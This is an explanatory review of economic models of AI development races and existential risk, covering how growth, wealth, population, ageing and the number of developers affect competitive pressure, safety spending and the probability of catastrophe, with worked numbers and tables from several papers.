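Extra money matters less to people who already have plenty. Economists use a number, γ, to measure how quickly its value falls as consumption rises. When γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling. A year of life, by contrast, becomes more valuable as people have more to enjoy in it.

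In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, A is the most that people could consume at the current level of technology, and x is the fraction they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning profitable but risky technologies. The annual danger is

δ × A^α × x^β,

where δ is a constant. With their example values of α = 1 and β = 2, doubling A while consuming the same fraction doubles the danger. But people could instead keep their consumption at its old level and put the whole gain into safety. That halves x, and the danger falls by half.

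A planner who weighs consumption against survival gives up no consumption for safety while people are poor, so the danger rises as technology advances. Once people are rich enough, the planner starts giving up some, and the danger falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with pollution that first grows and then shrinks as countries get richer. The prospect of faster growth also makes the planner more careful today, because a better future is worth more to protect.

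In the long run, the danger is proportional to consumption raised to the power 1 − γ. At γ = 1.5, it halves each time consumption quadruples, which is fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, the danger doesn't fall fast enough, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

Their simulation sets the present danger at about 0.1 percent a year and economic growth at 2 percent. The danger rises for another 25 years, to nearly 0.2 percent, and then declines. Humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65 percent, and jumping ten years ahead would raise it by only 0.7 percentage points.

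### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept for the growth that AI could bring. In the simplest version, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. Society should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 10 percent gain is ten times the 1 percent risk. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is currently worth about six times a year's consumption.

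With log utility, this value rises so slowly that society should use AI for 40 years. That would make consumption 55 times as high but carry a one in three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, with 57 percent more consumption and a 4 percent total risk of extinction. At γ = 3, the total risk is 2 percent. If the annual risk were 2 percent instead of 1, society shouldn't use AI at all in any of these cases.

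The same calculation shows why poorer people might accept more risk. At γ = 2, a country with half of America's consumption would use AI for about 11 years and accept an 11 percent risk, while a country 57 percent richer than America wouldn't use it at all.

In a second version, the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking for different benefits, including an immediate jump to infinite consumption:

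| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and lifespans double | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lifespans double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption is worth only a small risk, because well-being has a ceiling. Longer lives are worth much more, since they offset the risk of death directly. The prospect of longer lives therefore limits how cautious wealth can make people. By Jones's formula, when γ is above 1, people would still accept a 25 percent risk of death to double their lifespans, however rich they became.

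Jones leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until AI is less dangerous. The calculation also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction much worse, so they would accept less risk than the table suggests.

### What changes when rivals choose separately

Both models have a single planner who chooses for everyone. If the world instead consists of several equal states, each ignoring the danger it adds for the others, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's equations imply a higher long-run danger. With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, it is 1.7 times as high with two states as with one planner, and 3.6 times as high with five. The danger still falls as the world gets richer, but it starts to fall later and from a higher level.

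This example includes no prize for getting ahead. In a race, having more to lose may not make rivals more careful, because a shared disaster can count equally against each of their options and so not affect their choice, as in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Wealth hasn't ended other dangerous rivalries either. A planner for the whole world would have no use for nuclear weapons, yet some of the richest countries keep them.

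Timothy Currie's draft bachelor's thesis at the University of Bonn, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026), adds a race to Jones's first model. Two teams choose how long to use AI. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's choice affects the risk. The loser gets a fixed fraction of the winner's consumption. The leader must use AI for long enough that the follower would rather lose than take the extra risk of overtaking.

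Currie finds that the teams eventually stop racing. Using AI makes both of them richer, and the richer they are, the less winning is worth compared with staying alive. But they may stop far too late. In one example, the leader is ahead by the equivalent of 1.8 years of AI use, and the loser consumes 30 percent less than the winner. With log utility, the race lasts for 139 years of AI use instead of the planner's 40, and the chance of survival falls from 67 to 25 percent. Currie's formulas give these results for other values of γ:

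| γ | Planner's years of AI use | Planner's risk of extinction | Years of AI use in a race | Risk of extinction in a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% | 139 | 75% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 13 | 12% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 8 | 7% |

People who value extra money less take much smaller risks, but at γ = 2 or 3 the race still triples the risk. With log utility, a lead of 3.6 years instead of 1.8 would be enough for the leader to stop when the planner would.

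Faster growth also shortens the race in this model. If AI raised consumption by 20 percent a year instead of 10, the log-utility teams would stop after about 70 years, and the risk of extinction would fall from 75 to 50 percent. But the effect of wealth depends on who gets richer. If the follower's people start with half the leader's consumption and the lead stays the same, the race lasts about seven years longer because the follower has less to lose.

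These results depend heavily on the assumption that the loser shares in the winner's wealth. Currie bases the 30 percent loss partly on Japan, which lost the Second World War but by 1980 had an income per person about 77 percent of America's. If the loser instead expected to lose 90 percent, the log-utility teams would race until extinction was almost certain. Currie also expects rising danger to do more than growing wealth to stop a real race.

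### Which assumptions carry the result

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result applies when all technologies speed up together. They give a counterexample in which safety improves on a fixed timetable no matter how fast other technology advances. In one case, humanity has a 14 percent chance of survival if technology grows with the square root of time, and no chance if it grows in proportion to time. The 2013 argument for slower growth involves a similar problem, because money can do little to speed up safety insights that must come one after another.

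An AI race speeds up AI more than it speeds up diplomacy, lawmaking or defences against engineered diseases. The result therefore gives little direct support to racing, although some readers have used it to argue for racing. *AI acceleration*, from the newsletter Faster, please!, draws on the paper to argue that "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all." Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth makes the world safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

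The argument also assumes that giving up consumption can reduce the danger fast enough. If β is no larger than α, the danger can't fall unless consumption falls towards zero, and faster growth doesn't help. Nobody knows these values for future technologies, and they could change as new technologies appear. The philosopher David Thorstad criticised an early version of the model, in which consumption caused the danger. According to *Summary*, an online digest of one of Thorstad's papers, the most worrying risks plausibly come from advancing technology instead, so the model gives no strong reason to expect them to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model, in which the danger depends directly on technology, answers this criticism.

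They also assume that policy is optimal, at least eventually. If governments ignore the danger or can't agree on how to reduce it, faster growth may bring more dangerous technology without bringing more safety.

Richer people will probably pay more for safety even if these assumptions are wrong. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes models in which societies increasingly favour safety over growth as consistent with data. But willingness to pay reduces the danger only if people recognise it and can act on it together.

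### Would the benefit arrive in time?

Rising incomes could greatly reduce the danger from AI if it lasts for generations, but ordinary growth is too slow to help much if the danger lasts only a few years. In Gan's model, going from automated machine-learning engineering to superhuman science takes about 18 months. Growth of 2 percent a year would raise incomes by about 3 percent in that time. Under Trammell and Aschenbrenner's long-run rule with γ = 1.5, that would lower an annual danger of 1 percent only to about 0.985 percent. In their simulation, once the danger has started to fall, it eventually takes about 170 years to halve.

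AI could speed this up. At 20 percent growth a year, the 25 years of growth before the danger peaks in the simulation would take two and a half years. But AI that could produce such growth might already be dangerous, and people would have to build it before they could spend the resulting wealth on safety. Governments would also need time to pass laws and train inspectors. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) warns that an AI's values could become permanent before people recognise the risk, in which case the extra safety spending might never come.

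Some useful safety measures are already affordable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that spending $400 billion over ten years could cut the chance of an existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85 percent to 1.75 percent or less. That sum is about 0.06 percent of what the world is likely to consume in that time, so a lack of wealth can't be the main reason governments haven't spent it.

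## How population size and ageing could change the race

An economy can grow because people get richer or because there are more of them. A larger population can produce more ideas and give AI developers more customers and researchers. The population's age may affect demand for automation and the likelihood of war. Most research on these effects is not about AI races, so the links to competitive pressure are mostly inferences.

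### More people, faster discovery

Many economists, following Paul Romer and Charles Jones, treat new ideas as the main source of long-run growth. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once. Kuruc (2024), in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, starts from their standard equation:

growth rate of A = α × (s × N)^λ × A^(−β).

A is the level of technology, N is the population, s is the share of people who do research, and α is how productive they are. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress when λ is 1, but when λ is lower, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. β is how much harder each further percentage gain becomes as technology advances.

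If λ is 1 and both s and α stay constant, the level of technology depends only on the total number of person-years lived. Suppose a discovery needs 80 billion person-years. A population of 8 billion makes it after 10 years and a population of 4 billion after 20, but in both cases people live 80 billion person-years without it. A smaller population delays the discovery, but it also delays the births of the people who would benefit. Population size therefore changes how fast technology advances, but not how many person-years people live before each advance.

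Kuruc's model has no rival developers, but the paper gives advanced AI as an example of a technology that could cause extinction. If extinction comes when technology reaches a certain level and λ is 1, a larger population reaches that level sooner, but after the same number of person-years. If λ is below 1, doubling the population less than doubles the speed of progress, so a larger population lives more person-years before extinction.

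The same population also does the safety research. If safe and unsafe AI each need a fixed number of person-years, halving the population doubles the time each takes. Whichever would have come first still comes first, so population affects speed but not conditional risk.

The result changes if safety research is harder to divide among people, as Yudkowsky argued. Suppose that λ is 1 for unsafe AI and 0.5 for safe AI, and that a population of 8 billion would finish both in 10 years. With 4 billion people, safe AI takes 14 years and unsafe AI takes 20. With 16 billion, safe AI takes 7 years and unsafe AI takes 5. A smaller population would then be safer, at least in this respect, but it would spend longer exposed to other dangers, such as war, which was Christiano's objection to slower growth.

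Kuruc points out that if people lose some of what they know each year, a larger population benefits because more people use each idea before it disappears. This could matter for AI safety, where only a few people may understand a particular method.

Population could affect competitive pressure by changing how long a lead lasts. If a smaller population halved the pace of all research, a one-year lead would become a two-year lead. In Gan's model of three companies, doubling a one-year head start over both rivals raises the chance of winning from 55 to about 75 percent. A small advantage in research would therefore matter more in a smaller population, unless rivals used the extra time to copy the leader.

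### Customers and researchers

A larger population may raise the prize by providing more customers, much as Acemoglu and Linn found that drug companies develop more new drugs for larger markets. But a larger market doesn't necessarily lead people to put a larger share of their effort into research. In another part of Kuruc's paper, workers can either take an ordinary job or look for an idea to sell. More customers make ideas more valuable, but they also make workers more valuable to the firms that produce the goods. The two effects cancel, and the share of people doing research is

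s = 1/ε,

where ε is how easily customers can replace one product with another. If ε is 5, a fifth of people do research whether the population is 4 billion or 8 billion.

Population growth can have a different effect from population size. An idea can earn money for years, so research pays better when the number of customers is rising and less well when it is falling. According to *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026), humanity is probably now below replacement fertility, the birth rate needed to keep the population stable in the long run. This could slightly weaken the incentive to do research, but AI developers' sales also depend on how rich their customers are and how much work each one gives to AI.

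A larger population also contains more potential researchers. Where they work depends partly on migration, which can change much faster than birth rates. Political Violence at a Glance's *Why Old Societies are the Most Peaceful* (2019) attributes the relative youth of the American population largely to immigration. It predicts that ageing will help the United States stay ahead of China, provided future governments don't sharply restrict immigration. Oros, in *The End of American Exceptionalism?*, warns that the United States is heading for slower population growth and faster ageing too.

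Other countries may also compete harder for migrants. Pritchett (2026), in *Global Labor Mobility between Shrinking and Growing Labor Forces*, expects the population aged 15 to 64 to fall in the richest countries and China, and to grow by less than 30 percent by 2050 in most developing regions outside Africa.

Population figures cover everyone, but a leading AI developer needs only thousands of specialists. The movement of a few research teams could therefore matter more to the race than a large change in the birth rate. In Armstrong and colleagues' model in which everyone knows everyone's capability, two states with capabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the highest enmity face an 80 percent risk of disaster. If researchers who account for 0.05 of capability move from the follower to the leader, the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 and the risk falls to 70 percent. The same move in the other direction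 raises the risk to 90 percent. But the follower's government may react to losing researchers by spending more on AI, which could undo the benefit of a larger lead.

### Do ageing countries automate more?

When workers are scarce, firms have more reason to replace them with machines. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) tested whether this happens in ageing countries. They measured ageing as the change in the ratio of workers over 56 to workers aged 21 to 55, and compared it with growth in industrial robots between 1993 and 2014.

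A rise of 10 percentage points in this ratio was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of 3 over the period. Ageing alone accounted for about 35 percent of the differences between countries in robot adoption. If the United States had aged like Germany, the gap in robot adoption between them would have been half as large.

Young people may move to countries with successful industries, so automation could affect a country's age structure, just as ageing could affect automation. To account for this, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted ageing from past birth rates and found a very similar effect. Ageing countries also patented and exported more automation technology. The cause seems to be the age of the workforce, not its size, because the result remained after they controlled for population size and growth.

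But ageing had no such effect on the use of computers. Acemoglu and Restrepo explain that industrial robots replace middle-aged and younger people in manual production jobs, which older workers find harder. Today's leading AI models mostly write, program and analyse, so they may be more like computers than industrial robots. The study is therefore weak evidence that ageing increases demand for AGI, although it is good evidence that ageing increases demand for factory robots.

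### Does China's shrinking workforce shape its AI policy?

China is a useful test because it is ageing quickly and is one of the two leading countries in AI. Haas (2025), in *The Coming Pax Geriatrica*, reports that China's working-age population will shrink by 23 percent between 2020 and 2050. Births seem unlikely to recover soon. Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, cites a survey in which the share of young Chinese women who wanted no children rose from about 5 percent in 2012 to 47 percent in 2023.

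By 2020, Chinese planners saw the coming labour shortage as one of the main problems they wanted AI and automation to solve, according to ChinaFile's *Human Resources Both Drive and Limit China's Push for Automation* (2020). *Enbarnspolitiken tömde Kina på arbetskraft* (Andersen, 2026), a Swedish business report, links China's investment in humanoid robots to the effects of the one-child policy and notes that the state is building a market before the technology is mature. A national programme requires local governments and state-owned firms to test and deploy such robots in 2026, according to *From dance to factory floor* (Tian, 2026).

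The clearest link to ageing is in elderly care. Global Times' *China unveils plan to boost childcare, elderly care services with AI, robotics* (2026) describes a November government plan that promotes AI agents, service robots and exoskeletons for elderly care.

Labour shortages can't be the whole explanation, though. China's employment plan for 2026 to 2030 requires officials to track how AI creates and destroys jobs. Stan (2026), in *China's five-year plan targets AI's impact on jobs*, calls this a political hedge. A government worried only about a lack of workers would have little reason to track job losses. China may have too few factory workers and carers but still fear unemployment among office workers. Robohub's *Robotics roadmaps from around the world spotlight of the month* (2026) also points to an industrial reason for the humanoid programme, which builds on China's huge manufacturing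 base.

Even if ageing makes China want more AI, it won't necessarily make China race harder to develop it first. Suppose robots that can do care work are worth 100 to a country that develops them and 90 to a country that buys them a little later. The benefit of being first is 10. If ageing doubles both values, the benefit rises only to 20. But if the country expects its rival to refuse to sell, the benefit is 100 before ageing and 200 after. Ageing therefore adds most to competitive pressure when countries don't trust each other to share the technology.

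Ageing could also make AI less useful. Haas points out that Japan gained little from the information technology boom of the 1990s. Its total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses labour and capital, grew by only 1 percent between 1995 and 2005, a quarter as much as in the decade before. Over the same period, the number of workers in their forties fell by 29 percent relative to other age groups. Haas expects other ageing countries to have similar trouble with AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo, however, found that ageing raised productivity in the industries that were easiest to automate. Japan is also only one country, and it had other economic problems in the 1990s, including the aftermath of a financial crash.

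### Are older countries more peaceful?

Ageing could calm the race if it reduced hostility between states. Haas argues that ageing makes war less likely because it slows economic growth, makes pensions and health care compete with military budgets, and leaves fewer young people to recruit. Older people also tend to be less willing to use force. Haas cites surveys from the 2010s in which older Chinese citizens were less likely than younger ones to want to send troops or to see American forces in East Asia as a major threat.

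In each year from 2012 to 2023, people aged 65 and over made up an average of 5 percent of the population in the main states that started violent conflicts, about half the 2024 average for all countries. But countries with young populations are often poor, and poverty could explain part of the difference.

Statistical work supports some connection between young populations and war. Brooks, Brooks and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Demographic Transition Theory of War* that countries with young populations can recruit more soldiers, pay them less and motivate them more easily. According to a review for ISSF, an online forum on international security, their evidence is convincing across four measures of population, including median age and fertility. However, the conflict data run from 1960 to 2001, when no great power had a population as old as several do now. The risk of war also didn't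 peak in the countries with the youngest populations.

Some researchers reject the prediction that ageing will make countries more peaceful. Oros (2023) observes that security tensions are rising in Northeast Asia even though China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are among the fastest-ageing societies in history. CSIS's *The Graying of the Great Powers* concludes that demographic change poses growing threats to security. Haas accepts that ageing will not end war, and that Russia invaded Ukraine despite its ageing population.

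None of this directly concerns AI races, but if countries become less hostile as they age, their developers may take more care. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with two developers, µ = 1 and no information about capabilities, lowering enmity from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces the risk of disaster from 44 to 17 percent.

But several of Haas's reasons don't apply to AI. A race to build AGI needs few young recruits and causes no battlefield deaths for voters to oppose. An ageing state might even compete with its rivals through technology instead of armies. Loyola Marymount University's *Asia's Aging Security*, an announcement of a talk by Oros, lists AI and autonomous defence systems among the factors that affect security in ageing Asia. Haas argues that technology can replace only some soldiers, because holding territory takes many people and drones need skilled staff. Even partial replacement would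 make AI more valuable to an ageing military, so ageing could reduce the risk of war but increase competitive pressure in AI.

### Do states take more risks when they expect to decline?

An ageing state may also think it must act before it weakens. Brands and Beckley (2021), in *China Is a Declining Power*, call this the "peaking power trap" and argue that China is dangerous because its relative power is near its peak. Beckley (2023), in *The Peril of Peaking Powers*, claims that such powers have been the most dangerous kind of country for the past 150 years. They grew fast enough to challenge others, and a long slowdown then gave them a motive to do so. In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Beckley concludes that slower growth makes China a weaker long-term rival to the United States but a greater threat in the near term.

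The argument is about military and economic expansion, but it could apply to AI. Suppose a state considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. If it deploys AGI now, it has a 50 percent chance of being ahead and an 80 percent chance that the AGI works safely, so its chance of success is 40 percent. If it waits, the chance of safety rises to 95 percent. Waiting therefore gives it about a 48 percent chance of success if it expects to be just as strong later, so it waits. But if it expects its chance of being ahead to fall to 35 percent, waiting would give it only a 33 percent chance of success, so it deploys now.

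Critics question whether China is in this position. China Leadership Monitor's *Organizing American Policy Around “Peak China” is a Bad Bet* acknowledges China's demographic problems, quoting Brands and Beckley's estimate that the country will lose about 70 million working-age adults and gain 130 million senior citizens between 2020 and 2035. But it opposes basing American policy on the idea that China has peaked. Noahpinion, in *Book Review*, agrees that preparing for a possible war makes sense but asks whether China is heading for long-term decline. There have also been few great powers in the past 150 years, so the historical pattern rests on few cases.

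The effect on the race depends on whether governments expect decline, and they may not. Haas thinks leaders might use force because they see a closing window of opportunity, but expects older, more peaceful populations to hold them back. Public opinion may restrain AI research less than it restrains the use of force, because much of the research happens in private and voters cannot easily tell how much risk a developer is taking.

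The most direct link between population and an AI race comes from a short comment on Yudkowsky's *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*. The commenter suggested that slow growth would keep birth rates high in poor countries for longer, making the world population larger. In a crowded world where many struggle to survive, people might then support bad decisions about AI "for short term nationalistic reasons".

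The commenter gave no evidence, but the idea fits with the finding that countries with younger populations fight more. It fits the present race less well, because the leading developers are in the United States and China, and the poorest countries have little influence over them. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick also find that fertility has fallen mostly in low- and middle-income countries, so the crowded world the commenter feared is becoming less likely.

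### Will population matter before AGI arrives?

Birth rates change the supply of researchers too slowly to affect most forecasts of AGI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress, gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, when a child born in 2027 will be 13.

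The number of working-age people also changes slowly. The 23 percent fall over 30 years that Haas reports for China is about 0.9 percent a year. China's more immediate disadvantage is having far less computing power than the United States.

AI agents are also weakening the link between population and research. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that in October its agents, working without human help, completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Their success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

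In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluator METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. In the Romer and Jones equation, doubling the speed of progress takes twice as many researchers if λ is 1, and about 2.5 times as many if λ is 0.75. No plausible change in population could increase the number of researchers that much in a year. METR's estimate doesn't cover tasks that are hard to specify, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

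To include AI agents in the equation, replace the number of human researchers, s × N, with

s × N + M,

where M is the number of researchers whose work the agents could do. With no agents, halving the population halves the research effort. If agents do as much as people, it reduces the effort by 25 percent, and if they do nine times as much, by only 5 percent.

This assumes that agents can do everything a researcher does. If some tasks still need people, population matters more. Suppose research effort is proportional to H^0.2 × M^0.8, where H is the number of human researchers and M is the number of agents. Halving H then reduces research effort by 13 percent, however many agents there are. Safety research may depend on people for longer than other AI research, because AI is still poor at judging which safety ideas are worth pursuing. A shortage of people could therefore slow safety work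 more than capabilities work, whereas it would slow safety work less if the only difference were that safety research is harder to divide among researchers.

Ageing and migration can affect the race sooner than births can, because the people who will retire by 2040 are already at work and a government can change its immigration rules in months. Expectations can affect it even sooner, since a government that fears decline in 2050 may decide to race now.

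A government that expects AI to do most work by 2040 has less reason to worry about a shrinking workforce, provided it can get enough AI. If it expects a rival to control the supply of AI, an ageing population gives it another reason to want to win the race.

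## Why the models disagree about the number of developers

Economic and population growth can bring new developers into the race, which makes it more dangerous in some models but not in others. Most of this disagreement comes from four assumptions: whose carelessness causes a disaster, whether a new developer brings its own resources or takes a share of a fixed pool, whether it adds danger of its own, and how decisive a lead is.

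| Model | Whose carelessness causes a disaster | A new developer's resources | Danger it adds | Decisiveness of a lead | Effect of going beyond two developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner's | Its own | None unless it wins | Highest score always wins | Usually more risk |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The winner's | A share of a fixed pool | None unless it wins | First to AGI wins | More speed and more risk |
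| Polborn | The least careful developer's | Its own | None | Adjustable | Less risk, if survival is worth more than winning |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | The most advanced developer's | Its own | None | Adjustable | A later stopping point, in one example |
| Gan, main version | Every developer's | Its own | None, as more developers share the same total | Adjustable | More speed and more risk |
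| Gan, alternative version | Every developer's | Its own | As much as each existing one | Adjustable | More risk, but not always more speed |

### How one assumption can reverse the answer

In Polborn's model, a developer shares any extra danger it creates, whoever wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it shares that danger only if it wins, and more rivals make winning less likely.

This difference alone is enough to reverse Polborn's result. If everything else in the model stays the same but only the winner can cause a disaster, the measure of competitive pressure changes from

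α(N − 1)π/(N(N + π)) to α(N − 1)π/(N(1 + π)),

where N is the number of developers, α is decisiveness and π is the value of winning relative to survival. When π is below 1, the first expression never rises as developers join, while the second always does. With α = 1, π = 0.1 and a risk that rises in proportion to the freedom developers give their AI, the chance of catastrophe is:

| Developers | The least careful sets the risk | Only the winner can cause a disaster |
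|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 7.6% |

The source of a new developer's resources affects the speed of development more than the conditional risk. In the simplified version of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among eight firms instead of two shortens the average wait for AGI by less than two years. If six firms join two others and bring their own resources, the conditional risk rises by about as much as it does with a fixed pool, but the wait falls from 32 years to 7. The total risk over the next decade therefore rises much more when new firms bring their own resources.

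Similarity between developers' systems affects how much the developers rush, as well as the chance of shared flaws. Choi and colleagues find that similarity makes a race to the bottom more likely, because a developer gains most from deploying first when its rival's system will also turn out to be safe and compete for the same customers, and similar systems are more likely to be safe together.

A more decisive contest usually raises competitive pressure, but it can discourage a developer that has fallen behind. In one example in *Racing to Ruin*, as the contest becomes more decisive, the latest point at which two firms might stop moves further out. The earliest point moves out at first but then moves back, because a firm far behind has little to gain from going further.

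### How Gan's model works

Gan combines the number of developers, the prize and the shared danger in one calculation. In the period from automated machine-learning engineering to superhuman science, each developer puts 5 percent of its compute into safety research, chooses how much to put into research on more capable models, and uses the rest to serve customers.

"The value of a month" is Gan's term for the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay would remove. Cumulative hazard, H, is the monthly hazard added up over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a probability of 75 percent corresponds to H = 1.39.

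At racing speed, an extra month of safety learning would reduce the cumulative hazard by about 0.108, while an extra month of exposure to existing models would add about 0.026. The net reduction, calculated from unrounded figures, would be about 0.083. If every developer took the extra month, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 percent.

As developers slow down, less danger remains to remove, so each further month of delay is worth less. A developer slows until the value of a month falls to its hurdle:

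Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The symbols mean:

- **N** is the number of developers, which is three in the main case.
- **r** is the discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth to a developer if it comes a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25 percent.
- **κ** is decisiveness. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5.
- **π** is the prize's share of the industry's total value, which also includes what the developers would be worth without the prize. Gan sets it at 0.5. Polborn's π measures something different, the value of winning relative to survival.

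The hurdle comes from what a developer would gain and lose by waiting a month while its two rivals continue. It loses 0.25 percent of its expected value because the payoff comes later. Its chance of winning also falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which reduces its expected value by another 2.5 percent because the prize is worth three times as much as the rest of the company.

A developer that waits alone removes only a third of the danger that all three could remove by waiting together. Waiting is worthwhile only if that third is at least 2.75 percent, so the value of a month must be at least 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, no developer falls behind and the developers count all the danger, so the value of a month need only reach r, or 0.25 percent.

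| Scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, with a prize share of 0.25 | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three, with a prize share of 0.75 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
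| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Four developers already put everything except the fixed safety share into capability research, so a fifth can't make them race harder. Removing one of three developers lowers the risk by 22 percentage points. That is almost as much as the 26-point drop from cutting the prize share from 0.5 to 0.25, which corresponds to shrinking the prize by two thirds.

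A common rule would also benefit the developers. By Gan's formulas, it would more than triple each developer's expected final payoff, even after discounting for the longer wait, because each would be much more likely to survive. This calculation leaves out the revenue they earn along the way. Bueno de Mesquita points out in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms may support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

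Most of the reduction in risk depends on a very long delay, though. If the delay is at most a year, even the best common rule leaves a 47 percent risk.

### How much of the race comes from the prize?

Both the contest and the hazard externality make developers in Gan's model race faster than a common rule would allow. Gan measures each effect by removing it from the model. The last column repeats the exercise with a starting risk of 25 percent:

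| What drives the developers | Risk if racing carries a 75% risk | Risk if racing carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 75% | 25% |
| Contest only | 33% | about 8% |
| Hazard externality only | 12% | about 10% |
| Neither, as under a common rule | 6% | 4% |

At the higher starting risk, removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule. But removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only 39 percent of the gap.

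The order matters because the two effects multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger it causes needs a hazard reduction three times as large to make up for any loss from waiting, including a lower chance of winning. Neither effect alone would make developers put half their compute into capability research. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

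At the lower starting risk, removing the contest before the hazard externality closes 69 percent of the gap, and removing it afterward closes 20 percent. The average is 44 percent, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause. The danger of racing therefore partly determines whether policy should focus on the prize or on making developers pay for the danger they create.

### When each developer adds its own danger

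In the main version of Gan's model, the industry's total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of developers. Each of three developers causes a third of it, and each of four causes a quarter. This assumption isolates how more rivals change incentives, but it also produces much of the result.

When a fourth developer joins, a developer that waits a month loses 2.66 percent of its expected value, down from 2.75 percent, because the prize becomes a smaller share of industry value. Even so, the hurdle rises from 8.3 to 10.6 percent, because each developer's own speed now causes a quarter of the danger instead of a third.

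In the alternative version, every developer causes as much danger as one of the original three. A new arrival then leaves the danger from each existing developer's speed unchanged, and the hurdle becomes

3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π.

With more developers, each has more rivals to take the prize from, which raises 1 − 1/N. But the prize is also a smaller part of what each expects to have, which lowers π. With Gan's values, the hurdle peaks at three developers. The risks in the last column are approximate calculations from Gan's formulas:

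| Developers | Hurdle, same total danger | Risk, same total danger | Hurdle, each adds danger | Risk, each adds danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 53% | 7.5% | 56% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 75% | 8.3% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 81% | 8.0% | 83% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 81% | 7.5% | 87% |

When each developer adds its own danger, five developers put the same share of their compute into capability research as two do, about 34 percent, but they create two and a half times as much cumulative hazard. A regulator who watched only how hard each company was racing could conclude that new entrants had made the industry safer, even though they had made a catastrophe more likely.

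### Why publishing every finding would end the race

Gan finds that if every developer published all its capability findings immediately, they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. They would all work from one shared frontier, so a developer that cut its research would delay everyone slightly without changing anyone's chance of winning. Moving faster would therefore no longer give a developer an advantage over the others.

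Publication would also remove the hazard externality. A developer that supplies a third of the shared research can delay everyone by a third as much as the whole industry could, and it removes a third as much danger. Because both shrink in the same proportion, the developer weighs delay against danger as the industry would. The risk falls to 6 percent, compared with 12 percent if the contest disappears but each developer keeps its own frontier.

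Gan describes this as an ideal that real releases don't meet. Developers might publish late, keep some research private or give foreign rivals useful findings. With κ at 0.075, a developer that kept a six-month lead over two evenly matched rivals would win 44 percent of the time instead of 33 percent, which would restore much of the reward for speed.

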